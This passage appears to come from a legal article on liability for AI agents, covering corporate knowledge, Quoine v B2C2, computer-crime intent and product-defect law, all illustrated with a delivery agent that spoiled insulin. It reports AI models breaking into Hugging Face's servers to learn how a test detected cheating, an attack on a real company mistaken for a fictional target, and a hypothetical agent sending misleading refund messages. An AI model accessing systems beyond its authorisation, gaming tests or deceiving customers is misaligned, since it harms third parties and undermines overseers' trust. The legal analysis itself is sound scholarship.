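Suppose the proposition is that insulin has been traveling in uncooled vans. The delivery company has a search tool that could match its delivery records against its list of vans in 6 minutes, with *r* = 0.05, *g* = 0.02 and *v* = 0.03. If the reference time is an hour, the score is 0.903 / 1.1, or about 0.82. With a threshold of 0.7, which Perrier uses in his simulations, the company knows. If it had no such tool and a clerk needed 16 hours to go through the records, the score would be only 1/17, or about 0.06, even if the clerk made no mistakes,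 so the company would not know.

Perrier then matches the scores to legal categories. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a good enough pipeline and got the answer. It has constructive knowledge, meaning it should have known, if such a pipeline was available but nobody ran it. Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding an easy and reliable check, and recklessness means relying on a pipeline the company knows is poor. For the insulin, nobody ran the search, so the company would have constructive knowledge. That is enough for many negligence claims but not for the False Claims Act, unless managers avoided the search deliberately or recklessly.

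The formula makes the argument more precise, but the answer depends heavily on numbers that no statute or court has set. If the reference time *T*₀ for the insulin search were 10 minutes instead of an hour, the score would fall to 0.56 and the company would no longer count as knowing. Lawyers would argue over *T*₀ much as they now argue over what is reasonable.

Perrier's toy simulation also produces an odd result. It compares a firm that uses keyword search with one that uses a language model on 62 invented documents. In the test of actual knowledge, the keyword search found the right documents without error, but took 5.9 seconds and scored 0.63. The other firm took about 2 seconds and scored 0.83. The threshold was 0.7, so the keyword-search firm did not count as knowing what was in the documents it had just found. Speed is relevant to what a company could have found out, but it should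 hardly matter once the company has the answer.

A deeper problem is that the formula only works once somebody has thought of the question. The delivery company could have checked for warm insulin in 6 minutes, but in the same time it could have checked thousands of other things about its vans, nearly all of them pointless. It is at fault for not knowing about the insulin only if something should have prompted it to check. Together, the engineer and the pharmacist had good reason to do so, so a court would still have to look at what the employees knew before deciding whether the company should have consulted its machines.

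### What the programmer knew

A court can ask what the programmer knew instead of what the machine knew. The leading example is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a contract case about automated trading. B2C2 traded cryptocurrency on an exchange run by Quoine. In April 2017 a fault left the exchange with almost no orders, and B2C2's program fell back on a price its programmer had set for such conditions. That price, 10 bitcoin for one ether, was about 250 times the market rate. The exchange's software accepted it on behalf of other customers, whose positions it was automatically closing. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

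Quoine argued that the trades were void because B2C2 knew the other side had made them by mistake. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court looked at the programmer, Mr. Boonen. According to RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*, the court reasoned that an algorithm of this kind is bound by the parameters its programmer sets and will generally do only what he programmed it to do. His state of mind was therefore the closest to the one behind the offer.

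WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* summarizes the test as whether the programmer had actual or constructive knowledge that only somebody acting under a mistake would accept the offer, and had acted to take advantage of that. The Court of Appeal considered the programmer's knowledge from the time he wrote the software until it made the contract, whereas the trial court had considered only what he knew when he wrote it. The judges found that the programmer, Boonen, had no actual knowledge of any mistake. They also held, as Asia Law Network explains, that the supposed mistake was about how the platform worked, and that a mistake of that kind could not undo the contract. The court held Quoine liable for reversing the trades by a majority of four to one.

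*Quoine* fits learned models badly. B2C2's program was deterministic, and *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* describes such algorithms as applying pre-programmed rules, so that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. More importantly, a person chose the rule. Many language models can be set to give the same answer every time, but nobody wrote that answer, and the people who trained the model may have no idea what it will be. No programmer wrote "tell customers that refunds cannot be guaranteed", so one cannot ask what the programmer was thinking when he wrote it.

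The longer period is more useful for an agent that works for months without supervision, because it includes what the people responsible learned along the way. A manager at the delivery company who read the refund messages in the second month and left the agent running would have known about the later ones before they went out. Lord Mance, who dissented in *Quoine*, would have gone further and asked what a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have thought of them. His approach does not depend on who wrote the program, so it would be easier to apply to a learned model, but it almost stops asking what anyone actually knew.

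### Duties owed by the company itself

Martin Petrin, a corporate law scholar in Canada, argues in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026) that liability built on one person's fault will fail more often as people do less of the work, and that companies should answer directly for how they behave as organizations. A court would ask whether the enterprise as a whole met an objective standard of care. For the warm insulin, it would not matter which employee knew what, because the company owed its patients a system that kept insulin cold and did not have one.

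Petrin reports in *Corporate Accountability for AI* that courts have so far judged AI cases by looking at the organization's conduct rather than at misconduct by the system itself. The Air Canada decision fits this description.

Petrin also finds some support in American law for a company-level state of mind. He cites *Gutter v. DuPont* (2000) and *Romo v. Ford Motor* (2002) as cases in which courts recognized "collective scienter" (scienter means guilty knowledge) or something similar. His reading is more favorable to the idea than that of Nyquist and colleagues, and the SAIC decision counts against it, at least for the False Claims Act. England and Canada offer less support, because a company there is directly at fault only through people senior enough to count as its directing mind, and is otherwise vicariously liable for its staff.

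A duty of care owed by the company would help the patient but not the refund customers, because attributing carelessness to the company does not prove fraud. Petrin accepts that a gap remains where an offense requires intent or knowledge that nobody behind the AI system had. He expects such cases to be rare, since one can usually trace the harm to a failure in design, testing or supervision. Tracing the harm to such a failure helps a victim who wants compensation, but not a prosecutor who has to prove intent.

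### The intent gap in computer-crime law

The gap can be wide under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Its central offense is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. Some of its provisions on damage require only recklessness about the damage, or no fault at all, but they still require intentional access. In 1986 Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in the central offense so that the law would not cover people who entered someone else's files by mistake.

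It is no defense that a program did the breaking in. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed many computers. He said he had not meant to cause damage, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the program to enter computers without authorization, and the statute did not require him to intend the damage.

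In the Hugging Face intrusion, by contrast, OpenAI's staff wanted the models to break into computers, but only inside the test. If nobody at the company intended the models to enter Hugging Face's servers, there is no employee's guilty intent to attribute to OpenAI under *respondeat superior*. The collective knowledge doctrine does not help much to establish intent either. One team had seen an agent reach the internet, and others knew that the models had reduced safeguards and had been told to hack. Together those facts suggest that OpenAI had reason to see the danger, which may amount to recklessness, but the statute requires intentional access.

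Diamantis's approach could supply the intention by treating the models' decision as the company's. Even then, the agents are hard to compare with employees. They apparently attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test detected cheating. A human employee who broke into another company to cheat on her own employer's exam would arguably be acting for herself, so her employer might escape liability. The comparison is clearer when the break-in benefits the company. If a human dispatcher broke into a rival's booking system to find her company cheaper vans, the company could be guilty, but it probably would not be if an AI dispatch agent did the same and nobody at the company wanted it to.

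The functional account of intention is difficult to apply to Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company that shared its name with a fictional target. The model had instructions to attack the fictional one, and the models in those tests kept writing that they were in a simulation. A person who honestly believed that would have a good argument that she did not intend any unauthorized access. Anthropic later found that the models were reckless, but this would not defeat that argument, because being reckless about whether one has permission is not the same as intending to enter without it.

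Victims can also sue under the Act, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year, but they too must prove intentional access. The Act expressly bars civil claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, so a victim cannot use it to sue a developer merely for building an agent carelessly. Hugging Face could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, which does not require intent, though the economic loss rule might keep it from recovering much of the cost.

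## Whether unwanted behaviour is a manufacturing defect

A victim who sues over a defective product does not have to prove what anyone at the company knew or intended, but for some kinds of defect she has to prove something close to carelessness. A seller is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was, while most American courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits. A developer that tested its model thoroughly might therefore win a case about the model's design but lose one over the same injury if the court called the problem a manufacturing defect.

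Courts have not settled whether an AI agent is a product. If it is, the patient who received the spoiled insulin would much rather prove a manufacturing defect, but her lawyers would have to explain how software that ran as written could have one.

### Departure from the intended design

Under section 2(a) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*), a product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised" in preparing and marketing it. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. The blueprint did not include a crack, and the other bottles don't have one.

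Courts made manufacturers strictly liable for such accidents partly because manufacturers, like employers, can prevent harm and spread its cost. Another reason was that victims would struggle to prove what went wrong on the assembly line. Sharkey explains that these reasons seemed weaker when plaintiffs began to challenge whole designs, so courts began weighing risks and benefits instead.

When a victim cannot identify a specific defect, Section 3 of the Restatement lets a jury infer one from the accident itself, a rule that lawyers call the malfunction theory. In *Myrlak v. Port Auth. of NY and NJ* (Coleman, 1999), a railway employee fell backwards when the back of his desk chair gave way after five weeks of use. His expert could test the chair only by working its levers and found no specific defect. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that at a new trial he could prove a defect without identifying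 it, by showing that the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and was not caused solely by something else, such as misuse. Plaintiffs have also tried the theory on computer-controlled machines. Beglinger (2019) describes a patient who used it to sue the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot.

Some courts limit when a jury may infer a defect from a malfunction. In *Ford v. Ledesma* (2007), the Texas Supreme Court overturned a $215,380 verdict over a pickup truck whose rear axle had come loose, because the trial judge never asked the jury whether the truck deviated from Ford's "specifications or planned output". In *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (Porter, 2026), the Third Circuit refused to allow the inference for a driver who said her airbags had gone off for no reason. The car still existed, and her side never took apart the computer that controlled the airbags,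 although her own expert had suggested it. Courts disagree about whether the inference is available when the product still exists.

This matters for AI because the model is nearly always intact after an accident. A court that followed *Coates* might tell the patient to inspect the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But Coates had access to her car, whereas the patient would need the developer's cooperation or a court order to get the weights, and nobody can fully interpret those billions of numbers. The patient would learn more by running the model again on the same orders.

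In one respect she would be better off than Coates, whose Ford was 14 years old and had been through three owners and several accidents, so any fault could easily have developed after the sale. A model's weights don't wear out, so unless somebody has altered the model, any fault in it was there when it was released.

Her main difficulty is showing that accidents of this kind ordinarily result from a defect. A chair that collapses under an office worker obviously has something wrong with it, but an agent that chose the cheapest van it was allowed to use might not, unless one already accepts that the choice departed from its design.

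### The same weights for everyone

Ramakrishnan thinks malfunctions of AI models are probably not manufacturing defects, because lawyers generally understand such a defect as a flaw in one particular item, not in a whole product line. Every customer who licenses a given version of a model gets the same weights. If the model tends to mislead people under cost pressure, every copy does, and there is no sound copy to compare with a defective one. A comment in the Restatement also describes a manufacturing defect as a "physical departure" from the intended design, which is an awkward description of a tendency acquired in training.

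Counting copies can't be the whole test, though. If a drug factory contaminates an entire batch, every bottle is bad, but this is still a manufacturing defect because the formula did not include the contaminant. A flaw shared by every item is a manufacturing defect when the items all fail to match an intended design that exists separately from them.

It is hard to say what a language model's intended design is. Ramakrishnan accepts that the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, can be part of its design. But he describes the weights as "discovered rather than designed", because training finds them by automated trial and error. A bottle factory has drawings of the bottle it means to make, but a model developer has a training procedure, the resulting weights and a general idea of how the model should behave. If a court treats the weights as the design, no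 intact copy of the model departs from it, but if the court treats the general idea as the design, every failure is a departure.

New Jersey's products liability statute could lead to either answer. It covers a product that deviates from the manufacturer's "performance standards" or from "otherwise identical units". The refund messages might well violate a developer's performance standards, but an otherwise identical model would probably have sent them too. Since either kind of deviation is enough, the statute gives plaintiffs more ways to show a manufacturing defect than the Restatement does.

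### The perfection tax

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in July 2026 that the Restatement's approach has a perverse result if the intended design is simply the safe outcome. He and Ramakrishnan are reporters (drafters) for the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project, which is preparing principles on physical harm caused by AI. Courts may well pay attention to both of them for that reason.

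Geistfeld compares AI safety measures with an airbag, which its maker intends to inflate in response to particular physical triggers. If it does so and the passenger is still hurt, the airbag has not malfunctioned. AI developers, by contrast, typically write safety objectives as things to prevent, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The intended design is then the safe outcome itself, so every harm the measure was supposed to prevent is a departure from the design. The developer is strictly liable for that harm, however good the measure is and however unavoidable the failure. Geistfeld calls this liability a "perfection tax" because it penalizes developers for adopting measures that reduce harm.

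Suppose that a model without a filter would cause 100 injuries a year, costing $300,000 each, and that victims prove a design defect in 5% of cases. The developer can expect to pay $1.5 million a year. Adding a filter that prevents 90 of the injuries would double that to $3 million if the developer were strictly liable for the remaining 10, and the developer would also have to pay for the filter.

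More generally, if the filter prevents a fraction *e* of the injuries and victims without a filter win a fraction *q* of their design cases, adding the filter raises the expected damages whenever

1 − *e* > *q*.

Here the filter would save the developer money if victims won more than 10% of design cases. They might, because a cheap filter that prevents 90% of injuries is the kind of safer alternative that a design claim needs. The tax is therefore most worrying where design defects are very hard to prove or a safety measure helps only a little.

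A court could also avoid the tax by describing the design more carefully. Airbag makers want passengers to survive, but nobody treats every death as a departure from the airbag's design. If a developer designs a filter to catch 99.9% of harmful messages and it does, the 0.1% it misses are not departures from the design either. This works only if the design states a failure rate, and an instruction such as "do not deceive" doesn't state one.

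Geistfeld would return to section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), which most states adopted. It makes a seller strictly liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user. Geistfeld argues that the section rests on a kind of warranty against malfunctions that frustrate consumers' expectations, although lawyers widely assume that its drafters wrote it for manufacturing defects. Because this warranty comes from tort law, a victim could rely on it without a contract with the seller, and the seller could not simply disclaim it.

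Under this approach, a court would ask whether the agent performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers who have been adequately warned of a product's inherent dangers don't expect perfection, so an injury alone would not prove a malfunction. A developer would no longer be worse off for writing down a safety goal.

Many courts would have to change their approach to adopt this. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, reports that about half the states have eliminated or restricted the consumer-expectations test for design defects. Much would also depend on what counts as an adequate warning. If a line saying that AI can make mistakes were enough, few failures would be contrary to expectations. The patient probably never saw a warning about the dispatch agent anyway.

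### Corrupted copies, bad training runs and rare outputs

A corrupted copy is the easiest case. If a transfer error damages the weights on one server, or a safety filter fails to load there, an agent running on that server departs from the intended design on any definition. An expert can prove this by comparing the damaged file with the master copy. Such a fault is the software equivalent of the cracked bottle, and an engineer would also call it a malfunction.

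A bad fine-tuning run is harder to classify. Fine-tuning is additional training on a narrower set of examples. Suppose a programmer means to penalize misleading answers but gets a sign wrong, so the training rewards them. The contaminated batch is the better comparison here, because the written plan called for a penalty and the training run did not follow it, although the fact that every customer receives the same bad model suggests a design defect. OpenAI's goblins were a design problem, because the reward for playful language apparently worked as written and its designers did not foresee the effect.

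If the deployer fine-tuned the model, the developer may escape liability as a manufacturer. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would treat the developer of a frontier model as a manufacturer unless a third party has substantially altered the model.

Rare outputs are the most difficult case. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent might handle the same kind of order safely 9,999 times and badly once. The bad output resembles the one cracked bottle, but if the product is the model, every copy has the same 1-in-10,000 chance of failing. An agent that makes 80,000 such decisions would get about eight wrong on average, with only about a 0.03% chance of getting none wrong. The developer could lower the failure rate, for example by having a second model check each decision, but this would cost money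 and slow the agent down, so the rate seems to be a design choice.

The same argument would apply to a bottling plant, which decides how many cracked bottles to tolerate when it sets its inspection budget but is strictly liable for them anyway. The reasons for strict liability therefore apply quite well to rare unwanted outputs, even though these outputs do not meet the definition of a manufacturing defect.

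The malfunction inference may not help the victim of a rare output either. *A Bridge Too Far* (2021), an article by the law firm Faegre Drinker, discusses the rejection of this theory when the alleged failure was a known risk of the product. A developer that publishes its model's error rate could argue that an occasional error is also a known risk.

### Published behavior specifications

A plaintiff can often quote a developer's published documents to show what the developer intended. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models both describe at length how the models should behave, and both call for honesty. If such a document sets out the intended design, the refund messages arguably depart from it.

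The developer would reply that the document describes an aim. An engineering drawing gives a measurement and a tolerance, so an inspector can check a part against it. Whether a sentence meets a general call for honesty is far more open to dispute, especially if the sentence is true but discouraging. A flat prohibition would be better evidence of the intended design.

An internal release standard would be better still. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it misleads customers in fewer than 1 in 1,000 test conversations. A version that ships despite failing this test departs from a measurable standard, much as a truck might depart from Ford's "planned output". If the version passes, a single misleading message does very little to show that it departs from the standard.

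A published promise may be more useful as an express warranty, which is a seller's specific, binding promise about a product. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would cover claims against developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and breach of an express warranty, but its synopsis does not mention manufacturing defects. A warranty claim would probably be easier for the delivery company than for the patient, because the company bought the service and may have relied on the promise.

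Other bills move away from the traditional manufacturing-defect category. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the proposed federal AI LEAD Act replaces "manufacturing" with "development or process used to produce" and permits an inference that a design defect caused the harm. The Future of Life Institute's bill would have courts consider a developer's safety protocols and testing before release when deciding whether a model is defective, whereas such precautions are no defense in a traditional manufacturing-defect case.

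### The warm insulin under each approach

If the weights are the design, the patient has no manufacturing claim against the developer, because the model behind the dispatch agent matched every other copy. She would have to claim that the design itself was defective.

If a court treats the safe outcome as the design, she has a strong claim against the developer, provided that it meant its model to avoid endangering people. The developer's testing would be irrelevant. The same argument could fail against the delivery company if the court looked only at the company's written goal, because that goal covered cost and punctuality, and the agent met it. The company that forgot about temperature would then be in a better position than the developer that wrote down a general aim of not hurting anyone, which is a good reason to reject this approach.

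Geistfeld's approach would probably help her, since anyone who orders insulin expects it to arrive usable. The developer would object that this expectation concerns the delivery, not the model, and that a business customer should not expect a general-purpose model to enforce a storage rule nobody mentioned. The result could depend on whose expectations the court considered.

None of this does much for the refund customers, who lost only money.

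The patient may be able to avoid the argument about software, because insulin is a product too. A vial that has spoiled in a hot van is no longer what its manufacturer intended. If the delivery company sells the medicines it carries, she could argue that it supplied a vial with a manufacturing defect, and the agent's reasons for choosing the van would not matter. Judges also have much more experience with spoiled goods than with model weights. But the company might answer that the vial was sound when it made the sale, and many states protect pharmacies from strict liability.

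## Design defects and failures to warn

A product can have a design defect even if it works exactly as its maker intended, so a design defect claim fits the patient's case better than a manufacturing defect claim. She would have to persuade a court that the agent is a product and that someone who sold it should have made it safer or warned people about it.

### Whether an agent is a product

Section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially. Other things, such as electricity, can count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Courts usually exclude software from this definition. Berbari and Laws, in *From Code to Courtroom*, give the example of *Jackson v. Airbnb* (2022), in which a federal court in California dismissed a product claim because the company's app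 was a platform that connected users. Statutes in Tennessee and Ohio define a product as something tangible, which leaves judges there little room to include an AI agent.

Judges separated products from services partly to protect doctors, accountants and engineers from strict liability for their professional judgment. Sharkey quotes a California court explaining that a defect in an article can be measured objectively, while a service is a human performance that courts judge by whether it was reasonable. An agent fits neither category neatly. It does a dispatcher's job, which is a service, but an expert can run it a thousand times on the same orders and count the mistakes.

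The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A 14-year-old boy in Florida became attached to a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional personalities, and later took his own life. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court for central Florida, let the product claims proceed only where they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged design defects included the app's failure to check users' ages, its lack of a way to report problems, and the characters' human mannerisms. The characters' remarks about sex and suicide were content, which could not itself be the defect, but Conway reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

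Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this line "illusory" because one can't discuss what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does. He also thinks that a developer's design choices are expression and that nothing intangible should count as a product. His criticism of the line is persuasive for a chatbot, whose human mannerisms consist largely of its words, but weaker for an agent that acts, because assigning a van does not express an idea to anyone.

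*Doe v. Lyft* (2024), which Berbari and Laws also discuss, is a closer precedent for the dispatch agent. Lyft approved a driver whose photograph did not match the one on his license, and the driver and an accomplice sexually assaulted a passenger. A federal court in Kansas allowed the product claim because the harm resulted from the way the app verified drivers. Approving the wrong driver is much the same kind of error as the dispatch agent's choice of the wrong van.

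Courts disagree about whether platforms and apps are products, even within one state. In 2023 a California state judge held that social media platforms were not products, though she let negligence claims proceed. That same year a federal judge in California examined similar platforms feature by feature and found that several features could be products. In 2025 a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's app was a product.

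*Garcia* may never reach an appeals court. Conway was ruling on whether the claims could go ahead if the allegations were true. According to the National Law Review, the court refused in July 2025 to certify an immediate appeal. Calvert (2026) reports in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that the parties appeared close to settling in January.

The argument has since moved to suits against OpenAI. In February 2026 a California judge grouped some of them as the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to pause another suit, over two deaths, because the state cases would not resolve all of its claims, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Despite the name of the California cases, neither step settled whether a chatbot is a product. A federal court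 in Florida might settle it. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked that court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing in part that ChatGPT can't be considered a product.

Legislators could settle whether software is a product by defining it as one, as the European Union has. The proposed AI LEAD Act would do so across the United States. A New Jersey bill would treat chatbots as products, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

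### Risk against utility

Most American courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits. Under section 2(b) of the Restatement, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Sharkey notes that few states have adopted this requirement in full.

California law is easier on plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan reproduces the state's standard jury instruction, under which the patient would have to prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that she was harmed, and that the design was a substantial factor in the harm. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time of manufacture, and that design's cost and disadvantages. Putting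 this burden on the defendant would help the patient considerably, because a developer has most of the evidence about what it could have built.

The comparison comes down to a short calculation. Let *C* be the extra cost of the safer design per delivery, *p* the chance of injury without it, *q* the chance with it, and *L* the loss if the injury happens. The safer design is worth having if

*C* < (*p* − *q*)*L*.

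Suppose a cooled van costs $6 more per delivery and removes the risk entirely, so *q* is 0. With *L* at $300,000, cooling is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1 in 50,000. One patient fell ill among the 800 insulin orders assumed earlier, and the true rate would have to be less than a sixtieth of that for cooling not to be worthwhile.

But the patient has to choose her alternative carefully. Sending all 80,000 orders in cooled vans would cost $480,000, more than the cost of the injury it would have prevented, while sending only the insulin that way would cost $4,800.

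She could propose several changes to the agent, each with its own problem of proof.

| Alternative | Who could adopt it | What the patient would need to prove |
|---|---|---|
| An objective that counts spoiled orders as a cost | Delivery company | On the same orders, the agent picks cooled vans, and the new goal does not lead it to some other harmful shortcut |
| A temperature constraint | Delivery company or integrator | The fleet records could show which vans had cooling, and using those vans for insulin was affordable |
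| Narrower permissions, such as a fixed list of vans for insulin | Delivery company or integrator | The software could enforce the list, and the agent would still be useful |
| Human approval | Delivery company or integrator | A reviewer would have noticed the uncooled van and stopped the delivery |
| Further training | Developer | A retrained or rival model asks about storage, or picks a cooled van, without becoming much worse at other work |

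Human approval is easy to overrate as a safeguard. Reviewing all 80,000 orders at 30 seconds each would take about 667 hours, and someone who had approved thousands of harmless deliveries might well stop reading. Reviewing only the insulin orders would take less than seven hours, but the reviewer could still catch the mistake only if the screen showed that the order needed cooling and the van had none.

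Further training raises harder questions. The National Law Review reports the argument that design-defect law may not suit generative AI, because nobody can trace a particular output to a particular piece of programming. But the patient doesn't need to trace it, because her expert can give two models the same orders and compare the results, just as an engineer can compare two cars in crash tests without a complete theory of metal. The models in Li and colleagues' benchmark differed widely, which suggests that she would often find one that did better.

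Such tests need many runs when mistakes are rare. If a model makes no mistakes in *n* independent runs, testers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a retrained model fails less than once in 10,000 deliveries would therefore take about 30,000 runs without a mistake. The insulin case is easier to test because the agent chose uncooled vans for being cheaper and would probably choose them again on most reruns, so a few dozen runs could be enough to show a difference.

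The expert would also have to show that someone could have built a safer model when the developer released the one in the dispatch agent. A safer model that came out a year later does not prove this by itself. If further training made a general-purpose model stop and ask more questions, a jury would also have to count the inconvenience to its millions of other users. The patient could respond that the training would have prevented other injuries too, but she would need evidence of those.

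### What an ordinary consumer would expect

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, and a jury can sometimes decide that without evidence of an alternative design. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the coordinated California suits, rely on this test, arguing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

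The consumer expectations test is much harder to apply to bystanders, who may have no expectations about the product. California extended strict products liability to bystanders in 1969, but courts have often still asked what the buyer expected. Ramakrishnan cites *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), in which victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued the manufacturer of fertilizer used in the bomb. The victims lost the product claim because they could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect.

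A similar problem could arise in a suit that an anonymous woman filed against OpenAI in April 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients. If so, ChatGPT may have done just what he, the user, expected. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes a design-defect claim, but it also alleges negligence and negligent entrustment, which means carelessly giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it.

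The patient who received the insulin is somewhere between a consumer and a bystander. She bought medicine and its delivery, but she did not buy or use the agent. The delivery company was the customer for the model. It told the agent to cut costs, so it could hardly have been surprised when the agent chose cheap vans. If a court looked only at the company's expectations, the patient could lose regardless of how dangerous the agent was to her.

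Ramakrishnan worries that the same focus on customers could distort the risk-utility test and even ordinary negligence. Car manufacturers have often put their passengers' safety ahead of pedestrians', and AI developers have similar commercial reasons to favor the people who pay them. Courts could instead ask what safety the public may legitimately expect, as European law arguably does, and the patient would then have a good case. He is not sure that American courts or legislatures are keen to make this change.

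### Whom to warn

A seller can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger that is not obvious. Most courts ask what warning would have been reasonable, and the plaintiff must show that it would have prevented the injury. That is hard to prove because nobody knows for certain how a person would have responded to a warning that was never given. Some courts therefore let a jury presume that people would have followed an adequate warning.

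In *Garcia*, the mother said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and this was enough for the claim to proceed. Goldman asks whether she would have seen a warning, since it was her son who used the app. The patient's problem is worse because she did not know an agent was involved.

Suppose the developer's documentation warned business customers that an agent may pursue its goal in harmful ways, and told them to set limits and review risky actions. If the delivery company ignored this, the developer could argue that it had warned the right party. Courts commonly accept a similar argument about prescription drugs, where a manufacturer can usually meet its duty by warning the doctor. But doctors prescribe for a particular patient and are trained to judge the risk. A dispatch manager may never think of the patient, and could easily read a general warning about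 AI as advice on protecting the company.

A warning to the patient would not have helped much either. Even if the box had been labeled to show that software picked the van, she could not have known that the insulin had got too hot. A strip that changes color in the heat would have shown this, but only the delivery company or the insulin's manufacturer could have put one on the box.

The developer's notice would not necessarily defeat her design claim. Under the Restatement, a warning is no substitute for a safer design that the seller could reasonably have adopted.

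A duty to warn can also continue after the sale. Sharkey points to section 10 of the Restatement, which covers sellers who know, or reasonably should know, that a product already in use poses a substantial risk. If the developer learned from other customers that its model kept putting refrigerated medicines in warm vehicles, it might have to tell the delivery company. Many developers could easily warn their customers because they still run the model for them.

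She also relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019). Manufacturers had supplied ships with equipment that needed asbestos parts to work, but had not supplied those parts. Workers developed cancer, and the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could have a duty to warn about the danger of the combined product. A language model also needs instructions and tools from someone else before it can dispatch vans. But *DeVries* was a maritime case, and the duty arises only if the manufacturer knows or should know that the combination is likely to be dangerous. A developer that had never heard of the delivery company's vans could fairly say that it neither knew nor should have known of the danger.

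Failure to warn is also harder for bystanders to a crime to claim, because the seller may not know whom to warn or what about. In one of the Florida State University suits, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Training, testing and monitoring

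Ramakrishnan is open to some form of strict products liability for AI, but he thinks the doctrine focuses jurors on the finished product when the real failing is often in what the developer did. Some of a developer's choices are clearly design choices, such as standing instructions that tell a model to put great weight on pleasing users. A jury can sensibly ask whether different instructions would have been safer.

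Much of a model's behavior comes from its weights, which nobody designs. Suppose the model's instructions were faultless, but the developer tested too little and missed a harmful tendency. A jury could still ask what an "alternative design" would have cost, but Ramakrishnan thinks this would be a confusing way to find out how much testing the developer should have done. In a negligence case, the jury could ask that directly.

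Monitoring is even harder to describe as design. A developer's staff might fail to notice that a customer is using a model to attack a power grid, even though nothing is wrong with the model. If software flags suspicious use for staff to review, the right amount of human review depends on how good the software is, but a design claim would cover only the software.

Ramakrishnan also imagines a separate model that monitors all of a developer's other models but never sends anything back to them. The developer has not sold this model, and it may not be part of any product it has sold. Whether a victim has a product claim could then depend on how the developer happened to connect its systems, which has nothing to do with whether the developer was careful.

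Most states let victims bring a negligence claim alongside a product claim, but the two can interfere with each other. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury could not find the company negligent in designing a vehicle whose design was not defective. A careful judge could limit this holding to negligent design and still let a jury find that a developer had tested or monitored a sound design badly. Ramakrishnan worries that jurors who have heard all the evidence together may not keep the questions separate.

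Sharkey responds that products liability has adapted to new technology before. Judges developed it for goods usually sold through dealers, so they first had to let people sue a manufacturer with which they had no contract. *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) did this for cars. Strict liability came later, with mass production. She would treat AI as a product when a claim concerns something that exposes society to grave and widespread harm. She also argues that a developer's choices about training data and testing can be evidence for a product claim.

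Her strongest argument is that a product claim focuses on the defect rather than on the developer's practices, which are often hard for a victim to find out about. The patient might prove her case with reruns of the agent, a comparison with other models and the price of a cooled van, without having to discover who approved which training run, or why. This advantage is smaller than it first appears, because developers also tend to hold the evidence about feasible alternatives, but California's rule on the burden of proof makes up for some of that. The argument seems a better answer to Ramakrishnan for an injury like the patient's, which an expert can probably reproduce, than for a failure of monitoring, where a perfect copy of the model would reveal nothing wrong.

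### Models that nobody sold

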